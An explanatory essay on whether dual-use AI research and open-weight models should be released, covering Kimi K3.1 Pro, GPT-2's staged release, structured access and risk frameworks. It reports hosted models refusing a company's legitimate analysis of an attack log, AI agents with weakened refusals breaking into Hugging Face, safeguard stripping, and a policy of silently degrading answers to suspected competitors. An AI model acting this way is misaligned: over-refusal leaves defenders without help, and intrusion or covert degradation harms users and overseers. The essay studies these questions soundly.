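# Open Publication of Dual-Use AI Research and Society's Capacity to Absorb the Harm

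## What AI researchers release and why some of it is dual-use

AI researchers publish much of their work, including papers, code, data and, increasingly, trained models that anyone can download. Some of this work is dual-use, meaning that people can use it to do good or to do serious harm. For example, a model that finds weak points in a hospital's network can help the hospital fix them or help a criminal break in. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether to release such work and on what terms. The debate became more urgent in 2026, when models with real hacking ability became free to download.

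In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to write prose and computer code). During development, it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the cuts. Moonshot said it did not want a downloadable model to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to the launch post on Kimi, the company's own site, the model was available immediately as an online service and would be available to download by 4 November.

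Even after the cuts, the model outscored its predecessor, so Moonshot gave the public more hacking capability than before, though less than it could have. The company also had a reason not to cut further. It pointed out that downloadable models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that few people examine.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, coined the term "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful uses, according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026). In export control, it still usually means "civilian and military". *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) records a wider meaning that covers anything with both beneficial and harmful purposes. The wider meaning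 suits AI better, since the attacker may be a fraudster and the defender a hospital.

The term "dual-use" covers almost everything unless it has a threshold. A model that corrects grammar, for example, also improves a phishing gang's emails. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, based its threshold on performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. Hacking is the clearest case of dual use. A vulnerability is a security flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of attacking through it. Finding the flaw is the first step towards both repairing it and developing an exploit.

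### What a stranger can do with each kind of release

Moonshot's decision concerned the model's weights, the about three trillion numbers that are set during training and used to turn an input into an answer. Weights are open when the developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and change. A hosted model stays on its developer's machines, and users reach it only through a service that the developer can monitor and switch off.

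AI developers often release several things at once. In July 2026, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and parts of its software for running the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. These parts differ a good deal in what they let a stranger do.

| Release | What a recipient can do with it | Skill and computing power | Can the developer withdraw it? |
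|---|---|---|---|
| Idea or theorem | Check it, extend it, look for a use | Expert knowledge, little computing power | No |
| Method in a paper | Rebuild the technique or the system | Research skill, plus the computing power to repeat the training | No |
| Code | Run the procedure and change it | Programming skill; computing power depends on the task | Only the original posting, not copies |
| Training data | Study what a model learned from, or train another | Storage for study, far more computing power for training | Only the original posting, not copies |
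| Benchmark (test tasks with a scoring rule) | Compare models, or train one on the tasks | Moderate skill and a model to test | Only the original posting, not copies |
| Open weights | Run the model in private, train it further, remove its safeguards | Little skill for a small model, a computing cluster for the largest | Only the original posting, not copies |
| Hosted access | Send requests and receive answers | Almost no skill and no special hardware | Yes, for one user or for all |

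Of the things AI researchers release, a theorem is usually the least useful to an attacker on the day it appears. On 16 November 2026, two weeks before publication, the AI company Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers a set of results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. One result was a new quantum attack. CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the attack against even the weakest settings of the current US standards would take far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 operations, which no one can perform. But the group expects the attack to improve soon, and no one can withdraw the published idea behind it. Defenders can also act on the publication. The group advised them to choose the strongest settings their systems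 can support and to build systems that let them swap one encryption scheme for another.

Code and data contain more finished work, but they also have practical limits. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that published code is largely useless to outsiders if it depends on software that only the developer has. Data is easier for outsiders to reuse. Many later datasets and models, including Meta's first LLaMA, drew on The Pile, a public text collection of 1,346 gigabytes.

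Benchmarks are designed to measure ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, measures hacking ability partly with a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. But a set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring can also be used to train a model to hack, and practice environments of that sort were part of what Moonshot removed.

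The cost of running a model from its released weights varies enormously. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, needed at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers, while the smallest versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more such processors for Kimi K3, according to the cloud company Northflank. Few criminals will buy that much hardware, but they can rent it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long run on its simulated networks with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, at the developer's advertised rates. Cost is mainly a barrier to running the largest models privately, where no provider can see how they are used.

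Skill is a weaker barrier than it seems. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort users into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. They stress that the tiers interact, because once one capable team has stripped out a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user needs only to download it.

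### Why weights differ from a paper

The reader of a paper still has to build what it describes, while someone who downloads a model's weights gets a finished tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that expense and needs much less expertise.

The developer also cannot get the tool back. Websites that host models can delete them, which puts off casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can post it again. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Licences do little to change this. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence terms forbade. Lambert (2026),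 who builds open models himself, adds in his lecture *Open Language Models* that courts have yet to test many of these terms.

The remaining difference is in safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that detect and block misuse. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse. Others run on the developer's machines, where the developer can filter requests and answers, monitor accounts and ban users. Someone who downloads published weights can run the model without any of these external measures, and can undo the refusals with further training. AISI reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models.

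Hosted models are vulnerable too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still get past the safeguards of leading models at a high rate. But the developer of a hosted model has a chance to notice the attack, fix the vulnerability and block the user.

This explains why Moonshot worked on the training material. Someone can remove a model's refusals, but doing so doesn't expose knowledge the model never acquired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering the data prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Tse and colleagues note, however, that a user can still give the model the missing information while using it. The Kimi scores suggest a second limit. K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor despite the removal of cyber material, so a good part of its hacking ability presumably came from general programming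 skill, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product.

### The release spectrum and the case of GPT-2

Developers have long had more choices than "open" and "closed". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, drew up a scale of six levels from the releases of 2018 to 2022:

1. Fully closed, where no outsider can use the system, as with Google's image generator Imagen.
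2. Gradual or staged release, in steps over time.
3. Hosted access through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Access through an API, a channel by which other people's programs send requests to the model.
5. Downloadable weights.
6. Fully open, with training data and code as well, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public.

As release becomes more open, outside audit and research become easier, but misuse becomes harder to control. The middle levels allow structured access, in which the developer sets and enforces conditions of use. Staged release fits the scale imperfectly because it is a timetable rather than a kind of access, and a model's final level depends on the last stage. A leak can also make a model available ahead of the timetable. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model,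 and the weights leaked twelve days later.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of English. It built four sizes and published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, came out in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI delayed the larger models because they could be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI used each stage to study the risks before the next, and gave four outside research groups early access to the withheld models. It also hoped the public would use the time to become a little more skeptical of what they read.

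OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 went only partly as planned. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently rebuilt the model. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group did, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI's monitoring found discussion of misuse but very little actual misuse, though it covered public forums, where governments and serious criminals do not plan their work. GPT-2 is poor evidence that delay prevents harm, because the feared harm did not visibly occur even after a similar model was in circulation.

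Release practices have changed a lot since then. Moonshot scheduled the release of the weights for K3.1 Pro, a model about 2,000 times larger, less than two weeks after opening hosted access to it.

### What it means to absorb a release

OpenAI's hope that people would adapt in the meantime has since become a formal part of some release decisions. Tse and colleagues argue that a release goes too far when the exposure it creates outpaces what society "can absorb". Exposure depends on what the model can do, who can get it and where they use it, so the same model may be acceptable in a well-prepared country and unacceptable in another. They leave the comparison to overall judgment and offer no unit for measuring either exposure or society's capacity to absorb it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "absorb" more narrowly, to mean keeping critical functions going during a shock, and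 treats recovery separately.

A claim that society can absorb a release is of little use unless events could prove it wrong. It needs three conditions, fixed in advance: the harm stays below a stated ceiling, the people and services affected recover within a stated time, and no irreversible loss occurs on a large scale. Suppose a release makes attacks on hospital computers easier. Anyone who says a country can absorb it should be ready to make predictions such as these, with figures invented here for illustration: emergency wards will stay open throughout, patient records will be back within two weeks, and deaths from interrupted care will not run into the hundreds.

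Tse and colleagues warn that small additions of risk can build up over successive releases, so the test's ceiling has to cover a run of releases and not just the latest. Özcan and colleagues caution that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety. It also doesn't show that society could recover from a serious attack.

The dispute over open publication is about whether researchers should release dual-use work under the ordinary rules of open science, which let anyone read, check and reuse a result. It is also about what happens once a dangerous capability is available to everyone, and which institutions must exist to limit the resulting damage.

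Supporters of full openness would publish, and Lambert lists their reasons as scientific progress, freedom, distrust of concentrated power and commercial interest. Advocates of selective withholding, including Özcan and colleagues, would take each step towards openness only with evidence that the risk is manageable. A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever any single developer decides, and would focus mainly on preparing for that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this priority where prevention is difficult.

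## The case for full scientific openness

Supporters of open release start from an idea much older than AI, that scientific findings belong to everyone. The sociologist Robert Merton gave this idea its classic form in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which described common ownership of findings as one of the unwritten rules scientists hold one another to. Under this rule, a discoverer earns recognition but no special right to use the discovery or withhold it. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist who left important results unpublished. Scientists admired Cavendish's talent, but Merton wrote that by the standards of their profession his modesty was "seriously misplaced".

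Under this norm, AI researchers would routinely publish papers, code, data and weights, though few of its defenders would publish everything. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes that regulators permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when its risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome remedy exists. The AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng compares a model to a hammer, which helps or harms mainly according to how people use it. But Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as detailed directions for hurting someone. In practice, "full openness" is mostly a view about the burden of proof. Its supporters want anyone who would withhold a model to show that it is dangerous, while advocates of selective withholding put the burden on the developer.

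### What science needs from a release

Openness lets other researchers check a result and build on it, establishes who deserves credit, and gives the public access to knowledge. These functions need different kinds of release.

Of the reasons for openness, giving researchers credit requires the least disclosure. Merton observed that recognition depends on publication, and a paper is enough to show who had an idea first. Downloadable weights may win a researcher more users, but they don't affect the claim to priority. Public access to knowledge also requires little more than a readable paper. People need to use the model to get its practical benefits, and a hosted service lets them do so, though only at the price, in the countries and under the rules that the developer chooses.

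What checking needs depends on the claim. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, identify several ways in which a hosted model can spoil an experiment. The developer may change the model without changing its name, or retire it. In one test of whether a number is prime, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60 per cent between the versions of March and June 2023, and no one can repeat the GPT-3.5 part because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions. A hosted product may also combine the model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, so a researcher can't tell which component produced an answer. And most hosted models return only text, without the probabilities and internal states that many studies need. Simplified a little, their conclusions are these:

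| What the researcher wants to show | Is a hosted model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI system can do a given task | Yes | Yes |
| A solution that others can verify, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| How well a particular model performs | Only if the developer keeps the version fixed | Yes |
| Which of two models performs better | Only with fixed versions and no hidden components | Yes |
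| Why a model behaves as it does, judging by its outputs | Only with both of those and fuller outputs | Yes |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging by its internal workings | No | Sometimes; it may also take the training data or code |

A mathematician can check a proof line by line without access to the model that found it, but someone studying a model's internal workings needs the weights and perhaps more. A high test score means little if the model was trained on the test questions, and the weights alone won't reliably reveal whether it was. Lambert therefore reserves the term "open source" for fully open releases, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

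Weights matter most for building on earlier work, because they let researchers adapt a model to their own field. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight family in 2026. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in 2026. Chinese models accounted for 60.5 per cent of open-weight use, and researchers at Chinese institutions were much more likely than others to choose an open model. Dunivin warns against reading the trend as a turn towards open science, because cost, performance, language and local availability also shape the choice. Still, a good deal of ordinary research now depends on open weights, and banning them would interrupt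 it.

### A finding or an instrument?

Merton's norm covers findings. A language model is partly a finding, because it shows that a training method works, but it is also an instrument, like a telescope. Astronomers publish their observations and methods. Their colleagues may expect time on the telescope, but they don't expect the observatory to give the telescope away.

On this view, scientists need enough access to a model to test claims about it, and developers could provide that without publishing the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, already lets scientists examine the internal states of widely used open models remotely. A company could offer the same for a hosted model, although Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did. Supporters of openness can reasonably reply that the company would then decide who may study its product and could turn away its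 critics. An independent body could make those decisions, but someone would have to create it.

Science already restricts some results and data. Hospitals don't publish patients' records alongside their studies, and governments classify the designs of nuclear weapons. Even Mozilla, making the case for open AI, praises a New Zealand broadcaster's Māori speech models, whose licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Merton acknowledged that common ownership had limits in practice, since it conflicted with patent law, under which an inventor could keep an invention from the public. He wrote that Einstein and other scientists had taken out patents to ensure that the public could use their work. In a footnote added after the war, he wrote that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their research.

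The scientific norm of openness supports a strong presumption in favour of publishing papers and methods. It also supports publishing weights when researchers can't check or extend a result without them. An older or smaller open model is often enough for this, but its results may not hold for the most capable models, so withholding those models still hinders some research.

### Secrecy, many eyes and the number of defenders

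The security argument doesn't depend on what science needs. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026), the security specialist Joshua Saxe argues that because hacking ability is dual-use, what matters is who adopts it, how, and how fast.

Saxe thinks defenders are better placed than attackers. They far outnumber attackers, have more processors, and control the software, so they can test it before release. They may also gain more from AI. He argues that skilled teams of attackers can already break into any organisation they want by traditional means, while defenders are losing and have every reason to adopt new tools quickly. He points out that AI that can help fraudsters deceive people has been widely available for a few years but has not revolutionised attackers' operations.

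Saxe also argues that secrecy fails. Attackers can use open models that are only a few months behind the best hosted ones, strip out the safeguards and train them further for hacking. They have little reason to rely on a hosted model when the provider's staff will monitor and block them. Stopping the spread would take more cooperation between the United States and China than he considers realistic. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, similarly asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily.

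Saxe argues for less than full openness. He wants advanced hacking ability widely available in hosted models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response, none of which a developer can impose on downloaded weights. He also wants more American open models, mainly because he fears that if US companies leave that market to China, models under the indirect control of the Chinese state will be running commands on servers throughout the democracies. He concedes that stronger American open models could give attackers more unmonitored capability and judges this the much smaller danger, but he estimates neither risk. His reassurance that no crisis had arrived also rested on evidence from mid-2026, and numbers alone don't settle the matter, because an attacker needs only one way in.

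Another security argument comes from open-source software, where the more people can read a program, the sooner someone should notice a flaw. Technology companies applied this reasoning to AI models in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of a model when they release it. But they argue that closed models can fail too, in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

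The comparison with software is limited. A programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line, but no one can read billions of weights that way. A software fix also protects everyone who installs it. When a developer improves a model's safeguards, the old copies remain in circulation, and an attacker will keep using one with the weaker safeguards.

The argument is strongest for flaws in *other* software, which many people with capable models can still find. But finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. A serious flaw in Log4j, a small open-source logging library, sat in public code from 2013 until 2021. Its discovery put governments, banks and critical infrastructure at risk worldwide, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). AI is adding to the number of flaws that need fixing. In July 2026 the Linux kernel project disclosed 442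 vulnerabilities in three days, most likely found with AI tools, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Saxe's own list of priorities includes a lot of dull maintenance, such as replacing outdated software and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Publishing weights may help people do this work, but it doesn't increase the number of people available to do it.

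### When hosted models blocked a defender

Supporters of openness found their best example in July 2026, when Hugging Face, which runs the leading website for sharing open models, discovered that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI (2026) later identified the agents as its own models, which it had been testing with weakened refusals.

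According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted AI to help analyse it. The team first sent the log to leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so they blocked the requests.

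The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran in-house, the stolen credentials in the log also never left the company.

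Hugging Face concluded from this that defenders should prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. The company added that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), calling open source the fastest way to equip every defender. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), Ng describes a similar experience soon afterwards, when coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI balked at a security review of his team's own program. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

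AI companies could instead give defenders wider access to hosted models. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face within days of the disclosure by admitting it to a programme for trusted security teams. This deals with refusals for approved organisations, but it is less use to a small firm that has never applied and discovers a break-in outside office hours. Open models also keep an advantage because defenders using hosted models must still send their logs, including any passwords in them, to an outside company.

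The episode is weaker evidence for releasing the most powerful models immediately. GLM-5.2 was about a month old and was good enough even though the intruders included a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Hugging Face needed a competent model that nobody else could block, and such a model can be some months behind the best. Uren drew a more worrying lesson. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its safeguards, and anyone can strip safeguards from open weights, so he expected open models to be capable of a similar attack before long.

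Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its account and Ng's are only two cases. They show that safeguards can lock out legitimate defenders, but not how often this happens or how much damage it causes.

### Who controls a hosted model

The argument about power concerns ordinary users as much as defenders. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Her view appeared in an MIT Technology Review article summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). However, she had argued earlier that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, at least at first.

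Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, compares open science with democracy because both are based on distrust of concentrated authority. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski was most troubled by the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

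Governments can use the same point of control. Forlini writes that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. No such order can recall weights that people already have on their computers. The market is also concentrated, with three providers accounting for roughly 88 per cent of US businesses' use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the open letter.

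Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, applies the argument to dissidents in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy. An activist who plans a protest with a hosted model has to trust the company with her requests, which a government may demand or an employee or spy may steal. Many people under authoritarian rule also lack a bank card that the company will accept. Running a model on her own laptop avoids these problems, though Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

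The secret police can download the same model, and they have more computers. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, in a paper excerpted by The Living Library, found that openness does not by itself disturb the concentration of power in AI. They add that large companies often use talk of "open" AI in ways that make the concentration worse. Hardware figures support the finding that power is concentrated. Nvidia took 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026).

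Gladstein's own essay shows how heavily the open-weights movement, which opposes concentrated power, relied on the head of the dominant chipmaker. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left his post, industry insiders feared that American support for open weights might dwindle.

Open weights give users privacy and an alternative if a provider cuts them off. Breaking up control of the industry would take more than open weights, as Konwinski says. He rejects unconditional openness and proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic funding and enough computing power for independent scientists to work on the most advanced systems.

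### Commercial interests on both sides

Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models, because they all need chips. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, because free rival models threaten their high valuations. Uren quotes a source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. OpenAI nevertheless signed the letter in favour of open weights after it was first published.

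Academics also have a stake in open models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, admits that research like his own at Cornell relies heavily on them, and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind. He thinks self-interest has crowded out the harder question of who will pay. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a large model takes expensive hardware and a lot of electricity. Open models therefore depend on companies or governments that see some advantage in giving them away, and that advantage may not last. In November 2025, a product director at Z.ai said it was "necessary to be open right now" for people to use the company's models. By the following July, the Chinese government was reportedly considering export restrictions on open weights.

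## The case for withholding some findings and models

Most people who favor withholding AI research would withhold very little of it. The strongest version of their position treats openness as the default, with exceptions only when the expected harm from a release is large and the release can't be undone. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so even a small chance of a huge loss can justify withholding. A paper on faster image generation would not qualify, because its expected harm is small. Hosted access to a hacking model would not qualify either, if its developer monitors for abuse and can switch the model off in time. Releasing the same model's weights might well qualify, because no one can recall them afterward.

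Because release can't be undone, a developer has reason to wait while it can still learn from more tests. But delay also does harm that can't be undone. For example, criminals may break into a hospital that the model would have helped to protect. The argument for delay therefore works only if the possible harm from release far outweighs the benefits lost by waiting, and it weakens once the developer has little left to learn. Özcan and colleagues say that a developer must not release a model at all if it can't do so safely.

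### Information hazards and the most optimistic lab

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to the risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. He thought such risks were easy to overlook because they are often subtler than physical dangers.

His typology includes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a dangerous fact that is already public. An author can often report a finding and leave out the dangerous data, but this does little good if the idea alone is dangerous. Even announcing that a lab has withheld something can be hazardous, because rivals learn from it that the method works. Model weights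 fit the typology awkwardly because they are data that people can use without understanding anything in them.

Well-meaning people can still release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group. The outcome depends on the member who rates the step most highly, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high.

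Suppose five labs have each built the same hacking tool, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each lab studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the tool is about 41 per cent. With twenty labs it is about 88 per cent, even though each lab is just as careful. If the five labs voted and followed the majority, a harmful release would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1 per cent.

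These figures hold only if the labs make mistakes independently. Labs that rely on the same flawed test will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes voting less useful. Giving each lab a veto could also block a tool that would do more good than harm. At the same 10 per cent error rate, this would happen 41 per cent of the time.

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. A lab could apply it by asking why others with the same capability have kept it private. The answer is informative only if the others held back because of the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they have a commercial reason to keep the weights private even when the risk is small. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 are a clearer example of the curse, since one group's decision to publish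 was enough to undo another student's decision to withhold.

### Access under conditions

Structured access, which lets people use a model on the developer's terms, is a middle option between secrecy and open weights. In a typical vetted-user programme, applicants prove their identity and explain their work, then receive permissions that ordinary customers lack. The developer monitors what they do and can remove them. OpenAI runs such a programme for trusted security teams and admitted Hugging Face to it after the July break-in.

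Scientists already share sensitive data in a similar way. Özcan and colleagues cite dbGaP, a US database of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which both give approved researchers access on condition that they keep the data secure. For AI models, they suggest verified downloads for researchers with suitable credentials, and sandboxes where people can experiment with a model without obtaining its weights.

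Verified researchers who download a model can examine its internal workings, but a single careless or dishonest recipient can make the release permanent by leaking the file. A sandbox avoids this risk but rules out some experiments. Both approaches need staff to check applicants, maintain the system and look for abuse. Özcan and colleagues say that developers who believe in openness should be prepared to pay for this.

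Structured access can also be a step toward open release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Because of the model's dual-use risks, the company first had vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then broadened access, including through an API, and planned to publish the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

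Withholding a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Tse and colleagues adopt it and would compare each new open model with existing tools and hosted models. A model that only offers help that is already cheap and easy to get adds little risk, however alarming its abilities look in isolation.

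The same test can support either release or withholding. A model that explains how to pick a common lock adds almost nothing to what videos already teach, but one that automates a step for which criminals previously had to hire a rare specialist may add a great deal. The answer often depends on what the model is compared with. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own figures, which support opposite conclusions. The released model solved 81 per cent of the company's tasks in exploiting real software flaws.

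| Compared with | Score on the same test | Difference made by K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open model | 33.3 per cent | About 48 percentage points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 per cent | About 5 points lower |
| A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5 per cent | About 10 points lower |

If attackers can download and run the DeepSeek model, that model is the right baseline, and Moonshot added nothing by this measure. But a developer that compares its model only with the latest rival can always find that it has added little, even as the whole field becomes much more dangerous. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, as well as each release.

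Hosted models are a less satisfactory baseline for judging the risk of open ones. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well behind. But a provider can detect and ban an attacker who uses its hosted model, while an equally capable open model would let the same attacker work unobserved. Tse and colleagues accept this elsewhere, arguing that an open model becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

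According to Tse and colleagues, most current evaluations don't systematically measure models against such baselines. Claims that a release adds "no marginal risk" are therefore often guesses, as are many claims that it adds a lot.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose a procedure for selective withholding in *Beyond the Binary*, completed in July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026. Evaluators would first test a model against specific threats, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and document the testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could then present a safety case, which links precise safety claims to the evidence for them, to show that the model is safe enough to release.

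The permitted access would depend on the result:

- **Open weights** would remain appropriate for most models.
- **Verified downloads** would suit leading models that exceed a safety threshold but offer clear scientific benefits.
- **Sandboxed use** would let a wider group experiment with a model without receiving the weights.
- **No release** would apply if none of these arrangements were safe enough.

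The proposal doesn't specify its thresholds, and its example from biology suggests experts will disagree about them. In 2025, the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both reported on whether AI could help someone create a biological weapon, and they agreed that creating one still required substantial human expertise. But the Academies focused on specialised biological design tools and RAND on general language models, and RAND was much more worried about how fast the models were approaching expert performance. A safety institute that relied on RAND would probably set a stricter threshold.

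Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any kind of access, which would leave most of the world without them. The tiers could loosen later if researchers found reliable ways to trace models and their outputs, but people can still get around current methods.

### Setting the threshold against society's resilience

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, makes the limit depend partly on the world outside the lab. It uses four factors:

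| Symbol | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| E | Deployment environment | Where people run the model, for what purpose, and under what rules and oversight |
| T | Threat source | Who or what could trigger harm, including malicious users, human error and faults in the model itself |
| C | Enabling capability | What the model makes possible without additional safeguards |
| R | Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand harm from AI and recover from it |

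A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together create more exposure than R can absorb. Evaluators weigh the factors together and place the model in a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) or a red zone (release suspended by the developer).

In this hypothetical example, a developer wants to publish Heron, a model that writes software and runs on a single server. All the figures are invented.

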